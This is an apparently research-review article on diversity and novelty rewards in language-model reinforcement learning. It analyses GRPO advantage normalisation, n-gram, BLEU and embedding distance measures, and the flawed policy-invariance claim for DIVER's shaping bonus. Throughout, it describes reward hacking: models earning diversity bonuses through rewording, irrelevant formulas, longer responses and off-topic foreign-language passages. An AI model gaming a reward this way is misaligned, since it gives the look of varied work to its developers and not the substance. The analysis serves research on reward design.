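# Superficial variation under diversity and novelty rewards in language-model training

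## How a diversity reward enters training and why rewording can earn it

Developers train most current language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. In mathematics and programming, the score is often a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check, usually of the final answer only. Some developers add a diversity reward or a novelty reward to this score. A diversity reward is given for answers that differ from other answers to the same prompt, and a novelty reward for answers that differ from past outputs or from what a reference model would predict.

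Diversity and novelty rewards both need a measure of how much two texts differ. Common measures can rise when a model changes its wording, notation, layout or length, or adds something irrelevant, even if it solves the problem exactly as before. Such changes are surface variation, as distinct from a change of approach, which alters the underlying strategy. Researchers began asking fairly recently whether diversity rewards produce new approaches or mostly new phrasings, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

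### Why developers pay for different answers

Training on correctness or quality alone tends to narrow a model's outputs. Probability moves towards answers that already score well, and a second good answer brings no extra reward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using NoveltyBench, which samples several answers to one open-ended prompt and counts how many differ in meaning. After training on a quality reward alone, the count fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

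The narrowing matters whenever someone samples more than one answer to the same problem. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30 per cent of its attempts. Eight independent attempts will include a correct one about 94 per cent of the time, but eight copies of one attempt will include a correct one only 30 per cent of the time. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

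Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether using a variety of strategies helps models solve problems. They gave three models ready-made plans for solving a problem, sampled several solutions from each plan, and compared equal-sized sets of solutions that covered more or fewer plans. The sets with more plans did better on pass@k and when a majority vote or a scoring model picked the final answer. But when they fine-tuned a model to seek several approaches, accuracy rose mainly on problems where the model could carry out the alternatives.

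Diversity may also help training itself, since an algorithm can only reinforce a good solution that the model happens to sample. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning*, compared 12 models on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Among models that solved more than 40 per cent of the problems on the first try, diversity correlated strongly with the chance of finding, within 16 samples, a correct answer that the first try had missed (R² = 0.81). Weaker models showed no such correlation. The result is suggestive, but the chance of finding a missed answer is only a proxy for the gain from later training. Yao and colleagues also measured diversity as the share of distinct equations, which does not distinguish different strategies from the same strategy written differently.

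### One step of GRPO

Most of the methods discussed here build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt the current model samples a group of complete responses, the rollouts. A checker scores each rollout, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the rewards in the group and gives each rollout an advantage:

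A = (r − μ) / σ

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the population standard deviation in this step, which is the square root of the mean squared deviation over all the rollouts. If two of four rollouts are correct, μ and σ are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the correct rollouts and −1 for the others. If only one is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so a correct rollout earns a larger advantage when fewer rollouts are correct.

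The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage. A limit on how far the probabilities can move keeps each step small, often together with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so the update cannot reinforce the rollout's strategy without also reinforcing its phrasing.

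When all four rollouts are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero. As Yao and colleagues point out, the group then contributes no gradient.

### Adding the diversity term

Hu and colleagues add the diversity score d to the correctness reward r with a weight λ, for a total of r + λd. Li and colleagues multiply the two, for a total of r × d, with d scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, an unusual wrong answer with d = 0.9 still earns 0.09 under the sum but nothing under the product. However, under the product, a correct rollout with d near zero earns hardly more than a wrong one. Li and colleagues prefer the product mainly because it avoids having to tune weights between rewards on different scales. In their comparison on open-ended prompts, the sum did about as well on distinct answers (5.23 against 5.49 for the product).

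When a diversity reward is added to the correctness reward, there is usually a correctness gate, a rule that gives the diversity reward only to responses that pass the correctness check. This is because, on a hard problem, it is much easier to produce a different response than a correct one. Hu and colleagues, who call the rule conditional shaping, also tried giving the bonus to all responses and to wrong responses only. In both cases, test accuracy dropped badly and the responses grew very long, because longer responses earned a larger bonus. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not restore the accuracy. Yao and colleagues restrict their diversity term, which rewards uncertainty in the choice of each token, to correct rollouts because they found that it otherwise increased diversity among the incorrect ones.

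The gate limits the bonus to correct responses, but the formula for d alone determines what kind of difference earns it.

### Two measures of difference

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Lee and colleagues define the n-gram distance between two texts as the Jaccard distance between their collections of n-grams, with repeats counted:

distance = 1 − (n-grams in common) / (n-grams in the two texts together)

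Identical texts have distance 0, and texts without a common n-gram have distance 1. Take the equation 3x + 5 = 20 and two short solutions:

- Subtract 5 from both sides: 3x = 15. Divide by 3: x = 5.
- Taking 5 away leaves 3x = 15, and a third of that is x = 5.

If punctuation and capitals are ignored and "3x" and "=" count as words, the first solution has 13 pairs of adjacent words and the second has 15. They share four pairs, all from the equations: "3x =", "= 15", "x =" and "= 5". Together the texts have 13 + 15 − 4 = 24 different pairs, so the distance is 1 − 4/24, or about 0.83, although both solutions subtract 5 and divide by 3. If the second solution instead writes 15 = 3x and 5 = x, the two share no pairs and the distance becomes 1, the same as between either solution and an unrelated text.

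Cosine distance works on embeddings. An embedding model assigns each text a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts of similar meaning should lie close together. For vectors u and v the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the distance between them is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Embedding distance should be less sensitive to rewording than n-gram distance. But it also reflects differences in topic, tone and level of detail, and the formula doesn't separate these from differences in method.

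Either distance yields a score for a single rollout by averaging its distances to the others in the group.

### Small differences on solved problems

Even a small λ does not make this harmless on problems the model already solves. Suppose four rollouts are all correct and have diversity scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56. The scores have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.0224.

| Diversity score | Total reward, λ = 0.1 | Total reward, λ = 0.001 | Advantage in both cases |
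|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.050 | 1.00050 | −1.34 |
| 0.52 | 1.052 | 1.00052 | −0.45 |
| 0.54 | 1.054 | 1.00054 | 0.45 |
| 0.56 | 1.056 | 1.00056 | 1.34 |

The correctness reward is the same for all four, so subtracting the mean removes it. This leaves λ times the deviation from mean diversity, divided by λ times the standard deviation of diversity, and λ cancels. The size of the differences also cancels, so scores of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 give the same four advantages. The product form gives them too, because r × d equals d when every r is 1.

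Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the effect for any small reward added to a reward for agreement on the answer. Their extra rewards score a model's confidence and the pattern of its uncertainty, but the algebra is the same. Implementations usually add a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid division by zero, so the cancellation is approximate. The effective denominator becomes the standard deviation of the extra score plus ε/λ. Gwak and Ritter use ε = 0.000001 and the sample standard deviation, which would change the outer advantages in the table to ±1.16. With their ε, even λ = 0.001 shrinks the advantages by only about 4 per cent. Hu and colleagues lower λ during training to guard against exploitation of the bonus. This has almost no effect on solved groups, although their cap on the bonus helps when several scores reach it and become equal.

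Suppose the fourth rollout is wrong and receives 0, while the other three keep their rewards at λ = 0.1. The correct rollouts get advantages of 0.573, 0.577 and 0.582, and the wrong one gets −1.73. The gap between the scores 0.50 and 0.54 now changes the advantage by 0.009, roughly two hundred times less than the 1.79 in the solved group. The same difference in phrasing is therefore negligible on a problem the model sometimes fails but decisive on one it always solves, and more groups are fully solved as the model improves.

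The table also shows two correct solutions with negative advantages. The update makes them less probable only because they resemble the others. *GDEPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards at once, proves that this can also happen in a mixed group. In a group of eight with one wrong answer, a correct rollout without a bonus falls below the mean once the other six correct rollouts earn bonuses of more than one sixth each.

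*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) presents the revived signal as a benefit, because learning would otherwise stall on groups with equal accuracy rewards. The signal is useful if the differences in score reflect something worth reinforcing. If the four rollouts share a method and differ in phrasing, the update reinforces phrasing at full strength. Gwak and Ritter describe a control that could separate these cases by computing the extra rewards as usual and then shuffling them randomly among the rollouts that agree on the answer. This preserves the spread of rewards but removes their connection with the texts. They also caution that advantages alone do not determine the size of a parameter change, which depends on the gradients, the clipping and the penalty for drift.

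One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, because the division magnifies tiny differences. Li and colleagues do this in their method, DARLING, so λ still sets the weight of the diversity reward. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward separately before adding them. If λ multiplies the diversity part after that step, it again scales the total on solved problems, but a spread of 0.006 in the scores still counts as much as a spread of 0.06, and now in mixed groups too.

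Subtracting the mean causes a different problem under a diversity reward. With ordinary rewards, it reduces noise without changing the direction of the expected update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), which compares GRPO with two popular variants, accordingly attributes the change of objective to how the standard deviation is handled, not to the mean. A diversity reward breaks the assumption behind this, because a rollout that moves away from the others raises their scores along with its own, and so raises the mean that the algorithm subtracts from it.

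Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that a bonus for pairwise distance keeps only (K − 2) / (2(K − 1)) of its proper weight in a group of K rollouts. That is three sevenths for K = 8, a third for K = 4 and zero for K = 2, where the distance is the same for both rollouts and cancels. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on quality combined with embedding distance, using two rollouts per prompt, the number of distinct answers among ten on NoveltyBench fell from 4.33 to 2.65.

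This weakening does not offset the magnification on solved problems. When all the rollouts in a group of more than two are correct, the weakened bonus is still the only part of the reward that varies, so dividing by the standard deviation restores it to full size. When only some of the rollouts are correct, correctness varies too, and the bonus stays weak.

### Surface variation, approach and purpose

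Lee and colleagues define when two correct solutions to the same math problem take different approaches, and they had human annotators apply the definition. The solutions must differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects: the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry; the setup of the problem, such as an auxiliary function or direct substitution; and the viewpoint, such as coordinate or synthetic geometry. Rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 changes none of these. The two solutions of 3x + 5 = 20 above share an approach, while plotting y = 3x + 5 and y = 20 and reading off where the lines cross is a different approach.

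Whether variation is superficial depends on what someone wants it for. A developer who samples many solutions to a hard problem gains little from a paraphrase, because it tends to fail where the original fails. A developer who wants training questions in many phrasings needs the variation in wording, and phrasing may be most of a poet's work. Li and colleagues print four replies from their trained model to a shopper who asks where to look first for a leather wallet. Two of the four name the same brand for different reasons, and they count them as meaningfully distinct, though a shopper who wanted four shops would not. In mathematical reasoning, the usual purpose is to find more ways to reach an answer, and the definition by Lee and colleagues fits that purpose well.

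Critics of diversity rewards tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is that a measure is inaccurate, meaning that it ranks pairs of texts differently from a careful reader who looks for the strategy. Researchers can test this on a fixed collection of texts with independent labels, without training a model.

Another claim is that training raises the diversity score without increasing the variety of approaches the model uses. To support this claim, a researcher has to train a model with the diversity reward and count its distinct approaches before and after, using a method independent of that score. The researcher also needs to train a second model on correctness alone for comparison, since the number of approaches may fall for reasons unrelated to the diversity reward.

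The most serious criticism is that the model writes text only to raise its diversity score. No score can establish this, so someone has to read the outputs, find text that contributes nothing to the solution, and preferably show that such text is rarer without the reward. Li and colleagues report such text from a mathematics run that rewarded unusual 4-grams, including passages in another language and remarks on the problem's difficulty.

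None of these claims implies the others. An inaccurate measure can be harmless in training. For example, with two rollouts per prompt, a bonus for pairwise distance has no effect on the update, however poorly it tracks strategy. A measure may also agree well with human labels on ordinary solutions but stop agreeing once a model is trained to maximise it, because training favours outputs that the measure scores too highly.

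## Testing diversity measures against human judgements of strategy

Lee and colleagues tested five diversity measures on mathematical solutions sorted by approach. Human readers labelled a small sample. The researchers checked a language-model judge against that sample, then used it to sort the rest.

### The human labels

Seventeen graduate students labelled 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 MATH problems. Two students labelled each pair. They read the problem and both solutions, then decided whether the solutions used the same high-level approach, based on the tools, setup and viewpoint described above.

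Lee and colleagues chose the pairs so that "same approach" and "different approach" would both be common answers. They sampled solutions from three base models (models without further training to follow instructions), threw out solutions with faulty reasoning and sorted the rest by approach themselves. They kept a problem only if it yielded two pairs with a shared approach and two with different ones. The annotators did not see this sorting. The problems are unusual in having several workable methods. Only about a third of the MATH training problems passed the filter, which required at least three distinct plans that a mid-sized model could carry out.

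The two annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80 per cent). Because their answers were split about evenly, they would have agreed on about half by guessing. Agreement was 91 per cent in intermediate algebra but only 67 per cent in geometry and in counting and probability. So about a third of the pairs in those two subjects have no agreed answer for a measure to match.

### The judge

Testing the measures requires far more sorted solutions than this, so Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach. It sorted up to eight correct solutions at a time, then sorted one representative from each group to find groups that shared an approach.

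With simpler prompts, the judge created too many groups, separating solutions with the same mathematical idea because they differed in notation, formatting, a verification step or an equivalent reformulation. In the final prompt, Lee and colleagues tell the judge not to create a new group because of such differences, and to merge when in doubt. Two solutions should usually go in the same group if the same one-sentence explanation covers why both work.

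They developed the prompt on separate problems and kept the 80 pairs for the final check. The judge agreed with the human labels 85 per cent of the time. On the 64 pairs where both annotators gave the same answer, it disagreed with them only twice, so most of its errors were on pairs where the annotators also disagreed with each other. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85 per cent overall but disagreed with the annotators on 7 of those 64 pairs.

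The sample is small. If the 64 pairs were independent, 2 misses would be compatible with a true agreement rate of about 89 to 99 per cent. Pairs from the same problem are not fully independent, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

### Scaffolding and paraphrase

Lee and colleagues trace the inaccuracy of common measures to two causes. One is shared scaffolding, the text that correct solutions to a problem have in common whatever their method, such as restated conditions, notation and the format of the answer. To measure it, they compute, for each word in a solution, the share of correct solutions to the same problem that contain it, then average over words and solutions. The median was 61.2 per cent. This shared text can make solutions with different methods look alike.

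The other cause is paraphrase that keeps the approach, as in the two solutions of 3x + 5 = 20 compared earlier. Paraphrase increases the distance between solutions that use the same approach, and scaffolding reduces it between solutions that use different approaches, so the two kinds of pairs have overlapping scores.

### Two approaches against three

Lee and colleagues then tested how often each measure ranks sets of solutions in the right order. They sampled 32 solutions per problem from each of three base models, kept the correct ones and had the judge group them by approach. They then formed pairs of four-solution sets in which one set covered one more approach than the other. A measure's concordance is the share of these comparisons in which it is higher for the set with more approaches, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Tier 1 compares one approach with two, tier 2 compares two with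 three, and tier 3 compares three with four. They kept only problems that supplied at least 500 comparisons, which left between 57 and 178 problems per model and tier.

Two of the five measures are n-gram distance, computed here on pairs of words, and cosine distance between embeddings. A third uses self-BLEU, which measures how much of each solution's wording recurs in the others. Lee and colleagues subtract the average self-BLEU score from one. Distinct equations is the number of different equations in the set divided by the total number. Reasoning-path divergence compares summaries of the solutions' steps.

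All five measures were reasonably good at distinguishing sets with one approach from sets with two. At tiers 2 and 3, concordance dropped substantially, and none of the measures reliably picked out the set with more approaches. The same pattern appeared with sets of six and with problems from OlympiadBench, a harder collection. Longer n-grams did worse than pairs of words, and none of the four embedding models tested, two of them built for code, made cosine distance reliable.

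Part of the drop comes from averaging over pairs. Four solutions form six pairs, and the average depends on how many of the six combine different approaches. Suppose the measure gives an average distance of 0.70 to pairs that share an approach and 0.76 to pairs that don't.

| Approaches in the set | Solutions per approach | Pairs with different approaches | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.70 |
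| 2 | 2, 2 | 4 of 6 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 5 of 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.76 |

The gap at tiers 2 and 3 is 0.01, a quarter of the gap at tier 1, while differences in wording add about as much noise as at tier 1. A measure can therefore fail at tier 2 even if it is just as accurate about individual pairs as it was at tier 1. The failure is still a flaw in the measure, because one that responded only to approach would rank every set correctly.

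Errors by the judge may also contribute, since three groups have three boundaries that could be wrong and two groups have only one. The human labels cover only pairs, so they do not directly show how well the judge counts approaches in a larger set.

To test whether averaging over sets was the problem, Lee and colleagues also compared single pairs. For each measure, they counted how often a pair with different approaches had a greater distance than a pair from the same problem with a shared approach. Cosine distance was the weakest measure for all three models, and bigram distance was the strongest for two of them. The rates were about as high as at tier 1 and varied widely between problems. They conclude that the problem is in the distances themselves, though the pair counts suggest that the distances are noisy everywhere and that averaging makes the noise matter most when a set already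 contains two approaches.

### Reasoning-path divergence

Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, designed their measure to ignore wording. A language model first summarises each solution as a short list of steps, and an embedding model turns each step into a vector. The algorithm matches every step aᵢ of the shorter list with the closest step bⱼ of the longer one and averages the m distances:

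distance = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ))

A solution that only spells out another in more detail scores low on reasoning-path divergence, because every step of the shorter one has a close counterpart. The order of the steps does not affect the score. In one example, one solution expands two products of polynomials to find the constant term of their sum, while the other multiplies only the constant terms. This pair ranked at the 87th percentile of all pairs in a sample by reasoning-path divergence, but at the 44th by cosine distance between the full texts.

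But in the pairwise test by Lee and colleagues, the measure did not beat bigram overlap. Averaging over steps is probably one weakness, because it lets scaffolding affect the score again. If two three-step solutions differ mainly in the middle step, with step distances of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.05, the score is only 0.23, even though the middle step may be the whole method.

Ju and colleagues had reported better results for reasoning-path divergence in their own test. For each of 100 problems, every method picked the two solutions it rated most different, and a language-model judge decided whether they used different strategies. The judge found different strategies in 53 per cent of the pairs picked by reasoning-path divergence, 48 per cent of those picked by embeddings of summaries, 44 per cent of those picked by a language model directly from the summaries, 40 per cent of those picked by full-text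 embeddings and 27 per cent of those picked at random. The comparison did not include n-gram distance, so it does not contradict the later result. Reasoning-path divergence did better than full-text embeddings in both studies.

The judge in this test was less reliable than the one Lee and colleagues used. It correctly classified 78 of 100 pairs that human annotators had selected and labelled. It recognised 41 of the 50 pairs with different reasoning, but it also classified 13 of the 50 pairs with the same reasoning as different. That false-positive rate of 26 per cent is nearly as high as the success rate of random choice, so perhaps very few of the randomly chosen pairs really differed in strategy.

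If the same error rates held in the main test, the true success rate would be (observed rate − 0.26) / (0.82 − 0.26). That gives about 48 per cent for reasoning-path divergence and 25 per cent for full-text embeddings, a wider gap than the raw figures show. However, the judge, like reasoning-path divergence, used summaries of the solutions, and the same model wrote and judged those summaries. This may have favoured reasoning-path divergence over measures that use the full text.

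### Tests on open-ended text

To isolate the effect of paraphrase, Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowd workers to write sets of short replies to a prompt. The workers were told to vary the wording in every set, but to keep the content similar in some sets and vary it in others. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a set with similar content includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". N-gram measures were poor at distinguishing the two kinds of set. Neural measures of sentence similarity did better, and human raters did much better than any automatic measure.

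*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a rerun of the benchmark that Tevet and Berant built from such sets. On completions of three-word prompts, a measure based on sentence embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the content labels, and a single threshold on that measure classified about 90 per cent of the sets correctly.

Embeddings thus do better than n-grams on these short texts but worse on mathematical solutions, probably because the solutions have more in common with each other. The short texts are one-sentence replies that may share nothing except the prompt, whereas solutions to one problem share a subject and much of their setup. An embedding mostly reflects a text's subject, which is the same for every solution to a given problem.

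Other researchers trained classifiers on pairs of answers that people had labelled as equivalent or different. The classifier in *NoveltyBench* (2025) was 71 per cent accurate on 100 pairs and outperformed three standard similarity scores (BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore). Li and colleagues' classifier reached 78 per cent on 100 held-out pairs, while GPT-4o and o1-mini agreed less well with the human labels. A general-purpose model is therefore not necessarily a good judge of sameness, which is a reason to calibrate one, as Lee and colleagues did.

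The failure at higher tiers has a partial parallel in creative text. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares automatic measures with a language model's diversity ratings for sets of ten responses. N-gram diversity is already near its maximum at a rating of 2 or 3, while embedding distance keeps rising across all five levels. Because the ratings come from a model rather than people, the comparison shows that the methods disagree but not which one is right.

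*Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) is more favourable to simple measures, reporting that BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and cosine similarity all correlate strongly with human ratings of story diversity. This need not contradict the other results. If stories that differ more in wording also differ more in plot, a measure of wording will look accurate, and Tevet and Berant had deliberately removed that correlation from their test data.

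Bad writing can lower human ratings of a whole set's diversity. Tevet and Berant saw this happen to varied sets in pilot experiments, so they asked raters to assess quality separately and then ignore it when judging diversity. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that the same bias may explain why one training method did worse with human raters than with the automatic score. The raters gave that method's stories only 1.8 out of 5 for quality. Even so, human ratings matched the study's own diversity reward more closely than they matched cosine distance.

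Partly because of this bias, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) uses a language model's ratings for its large-scale comparison. Lee and colleagues reduce the problem by asking a yes-or-no question about solutions that are all correct.

### Where one approach ends

Independent work in mathematics supports the idea that people can sort solutions by strategy, though it does not test distance measures. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted human solutions to 80 competition problems into 217 strategy families. On 30 of the problems, pairs of human coders agreed on 93.3 per cent of decisions, well above the 80 per cent in Lee and colleagues' sample. But this was probably easier than judging unseen pairs, because Yang and Zhang's team first reconciled the coders' provisional labels into a common list and then compared which entries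 each coder had marked. When people checked a sample of strategy labels on which two language models had agreed, they gave the same label in 84.7 per cent of cases.

Agreement within a study can be high even when studies use different rules for what counts as a different strategy. In one problem used by Yang and colleagues, the task is to count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One family of solutions considers each possible colour of the unused cube in turn. Yang and colleagues also include in this family complementary counting based on cases, and generating functions, which encode the cases algebraically. Ju and colleagues, by contrast, give direct casework and complementary counting as an example of different strategies. Lee and colleagues count a change of mathematical tool as a different approach, so their rule could also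 separate generating functions from casework.

The line is hard to draw even within one definition. Lee and colleagues print six solutions to a problem that asks for the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15. All six use the angle bisector theorem to divide the opposite side into 5 and 4. Four then apply a ready-made length formula, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. A reader could count three approaches by the tools used, or one by the decisive idea.

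In *ROAM-GRPO*, Duan and Thomson (2026) add a middle category for such cases. They have a judge sort solutions by core strategy, then label pairs with the same strategy as either variants or surface rewrites. Variants include substitutions, reordered steps and new casework, while surface rewrites change only notation or presentation. Ju and colleagues, however, dismiss a changed order of calculation as superficial. A model that learned to reorder its steps would therefore gain mathematical variety under Duan and Thomson's rule, but only surface variation under Ju and colleagues' rule.

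## Word-overlap and equation rewards in mathematical reasoning

Lee and colleagues tested word overlap and equation counts on solutions that models had already written. Hu and colleagues had earlier used both kinds of score as training rewards in a method called DIVER, published in September 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. One version of DIVER rewards differences in wording, and the other rewards differences in formulas. Both give the bonus only to correct solutions.

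### BLEU and new formulas

The wording score uses BLEU, a measure that researchers devised to compare machine translations with human ones. BLEU takes a candidate text and a reference text. For each n up to a maximum, usually four, it computes pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. If the candidate repeats an n-gram more often than the reference does, the extra repeats do not count as matches. The shares are then combined:

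BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c and r are the candidate and reference lengths. A rollout's textual diversity is the average of 1 − BLEU over the other rollouts in its group.

For the formula score, a program collects every formula that a rollout sets between the usual markers of LaTeX, a typesetting language. Repeated formulas count once:

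equation diversity = (formulas found in no other rollout) / (all formulas in the rollout)

Hu and colleagues checked the program against human counts on five responses, and it missed 8 of 95 formulas. This test did not measure how well the program compares formulas. The program stores each formula as a string of characters, and they describe no step for recognising equivalent formulas that are written differently.

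Suppose a problem asks for the height at x = 3 of the line through (0, 1) and (2, 5). Three of four rollouts give the first solution below, and the fourth gives the second:

- The slope is 2, so y = 2x + 1. At x = 3, y = 7.
- The slope is 2, so 2x − y + 1 = 0. At x = 3, y = 7.

The fourth rollout only rewrites y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, which Lee and colleagues do not count as a change of approach. One of its three equations appears nowhere else in the group, so its equation diversity is 1/3, while the other three rollouts score 0. If we count each number, letter and symbol as a word and ignore punctuation, its four shares for BLEU are 18/20, 12/19, 8/18 and 6/17. These give a BLEU score of 0.55 and a textual diversity of 0.45. The other three rollouts have a textual diversity of only 0.15 because each has two exact copies in the group.

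All four rollouts are correct, so only the bonus varies. With either score, GRPO gives the fourth rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. A group with only one correct rollout gets the same advantages, so rearranging one equation has the same effect on the update as being the only rollout to solve a problem. Real rollouts differ in many more ways, so a single change would rarely matter this much, but changes in notation and method still compete for the same bonus.

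Irrelevant formulas can raise the score too. If one of the three identical rollouts added 2 + 2 = 4, that rollout's equation diversity would rise from 0 to 1/4. A solution written entirely in words scores 0, however original it is.

### Which responses should earn the bonus

Hu and colleagues compared four rules, which gave the bonus to correct responses only, to all responses, to wrong responses only, or to all responses with a length penalty. Their conference slides report the best test score, 0.43, for the correct-only rule, with a response length of 1,500, presumably in tokens. The slides give no values for the other three rules, all of which led to poor accuracy. They list "length explosion" even for the rule with a length penalty, although the paper reports that the penalty reduced the growth in length.

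Equation diversity, the fraction of a response's formulas that appear in no other rollout, favors longer responses because solutions to the same problem share a limited stock of basic formulas. A response with ten shared formulas and two unique ones scores 2/12, or 0.17. Adding twenty more unique formulas, relevant or not, raises the score to 22/32, or 0.69.

Longer responses can also increase textual diversity. If a response is twice as long as the reference, at most half of its n-grams can match, so the distance is at least 0.5 even if it contains the whole reference. But the brevity penalty (BP) makes much shorter responses count as different too. At half the reference's length, BP is 0.37 and the distance is at least 0.63. BLEU alone therefore does not explain why responses grew instead of shrinking. Very short responses may be too short to contain the reasoning needed to earn the correctness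 reward.

The loss of accuracy is more surprising, because the bonus is small. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and cap the diversity score at 0.65, so a wrong response can earn at most 0.065, while a correct one earns at least 1. In a group with both kinds, correctness still accounts for almost all the variation in reward. The loss probably comes from groups in which every response is wrong. If wrong responses can earn the bonus, GRPO magnifies small differences in their diversity scores, just as it does in a fully solved group, and the update trains the model to write unusual wrong answers. A length penalty discourages only one kind of unusual answer, which may be why it did not restore accuracy.

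When every response is correct, the correct-only rule and the all-responses rule give identical rewards. The comparison is therefore evidence that the correctness gate protects accuracy, but not that it prevents surface variation among correct solutions. A correct solution can still contain text that serves only to make it different, like the foreign-language passages that Li and colleagues found under their 4-gram reward. The response length of 1,500 suggests that the gated model was not padding its solutions without limit.

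### Does the shaping leave the best policy unchanged?

Hu and colleagues claim that their bonus leaves the optimal policy (the best rule for choosing actions) unchanged. They base this on a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to speed up learning. Badly chosen extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle towards a goal. The researchers rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise moving away, so the agent rode in circles.

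Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of extra reward avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Each step from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. When γ = 1, riding in a circle earns no extra reward overall, because the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Under the theorem's conditions, the same policies are optimal with and without the extra reward.

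In DIVER, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, each new token is an action, and the potential is the diversity score d of the text so far. Over a response of T tokens, the extra rewards add up to

[γd(s₁) − d(s₀)] + γ[γd(s₂) − d(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γd(s_T) − d(s_{T−1})] = γᵀd(s_T) − d(s₀)

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last scores remain. Hu and colleagues set the diversity of the prompt alone, d(s₀), to zero, which leaves γᵀd(s_T), the diversity of the finished response multiplied by a discount factor.

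That is an ordinary bonus at the end of the response. GRPO uses only the total reward for each response, so with γ = 1 this is the same as adding the diversity score directly to the correctness reward, which Hu and colleagues warn can change the optimal policy. γ also could not be much below 1, because the bonus would almost vanish. With γ = 0.99 and 1,500 tokens, the bonus would be multiplied by about 0.0000003.

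The claimed equivalence fails in a small example. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions with diversity scores of 0.2 and 0.6. Without the bonus, both receive a reward of 1, so a model that always writes the first is optimal. With the bonus, at λ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the rewards are 1.02 and 1.06, so only a model that always writes the second is optimal.

The theorem does not cover this case because of how its episodes end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the remainder shrinks to zero if a task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. For tasks without discounting, Ng and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches a single absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where it earns no further reward. The remainder is then the same for every policy. DIVER's responses end in different texts with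 different diversity scores, so the remainder depends on what the model writes.

Each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one, so the final state's potential stays in the total. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 with a potential of 10. Without discounting and with a starting potential of 0, the totals become 1,000 and 110, so the worse goal has the higher total. Grześ concludes that the potential at the goal must be zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), whom Hu and colleagues cite for their shaping scheme, give the same condition for every terminal state in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

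The proof in the DIVER paper fails at the last token because it subtracts λd(s′) from the future value of every next state s′, including the finished response. The future value of a finished response is zero with or without the bonus, so nothing offsets its diversity reward.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the standard repair, which is to set the potential to zero at the last step. In DIVER this would make the total diversity reward zero for every response. GRPO uses only that total, so DIVER's bonus cannot satisfy the theorem and still influence training.

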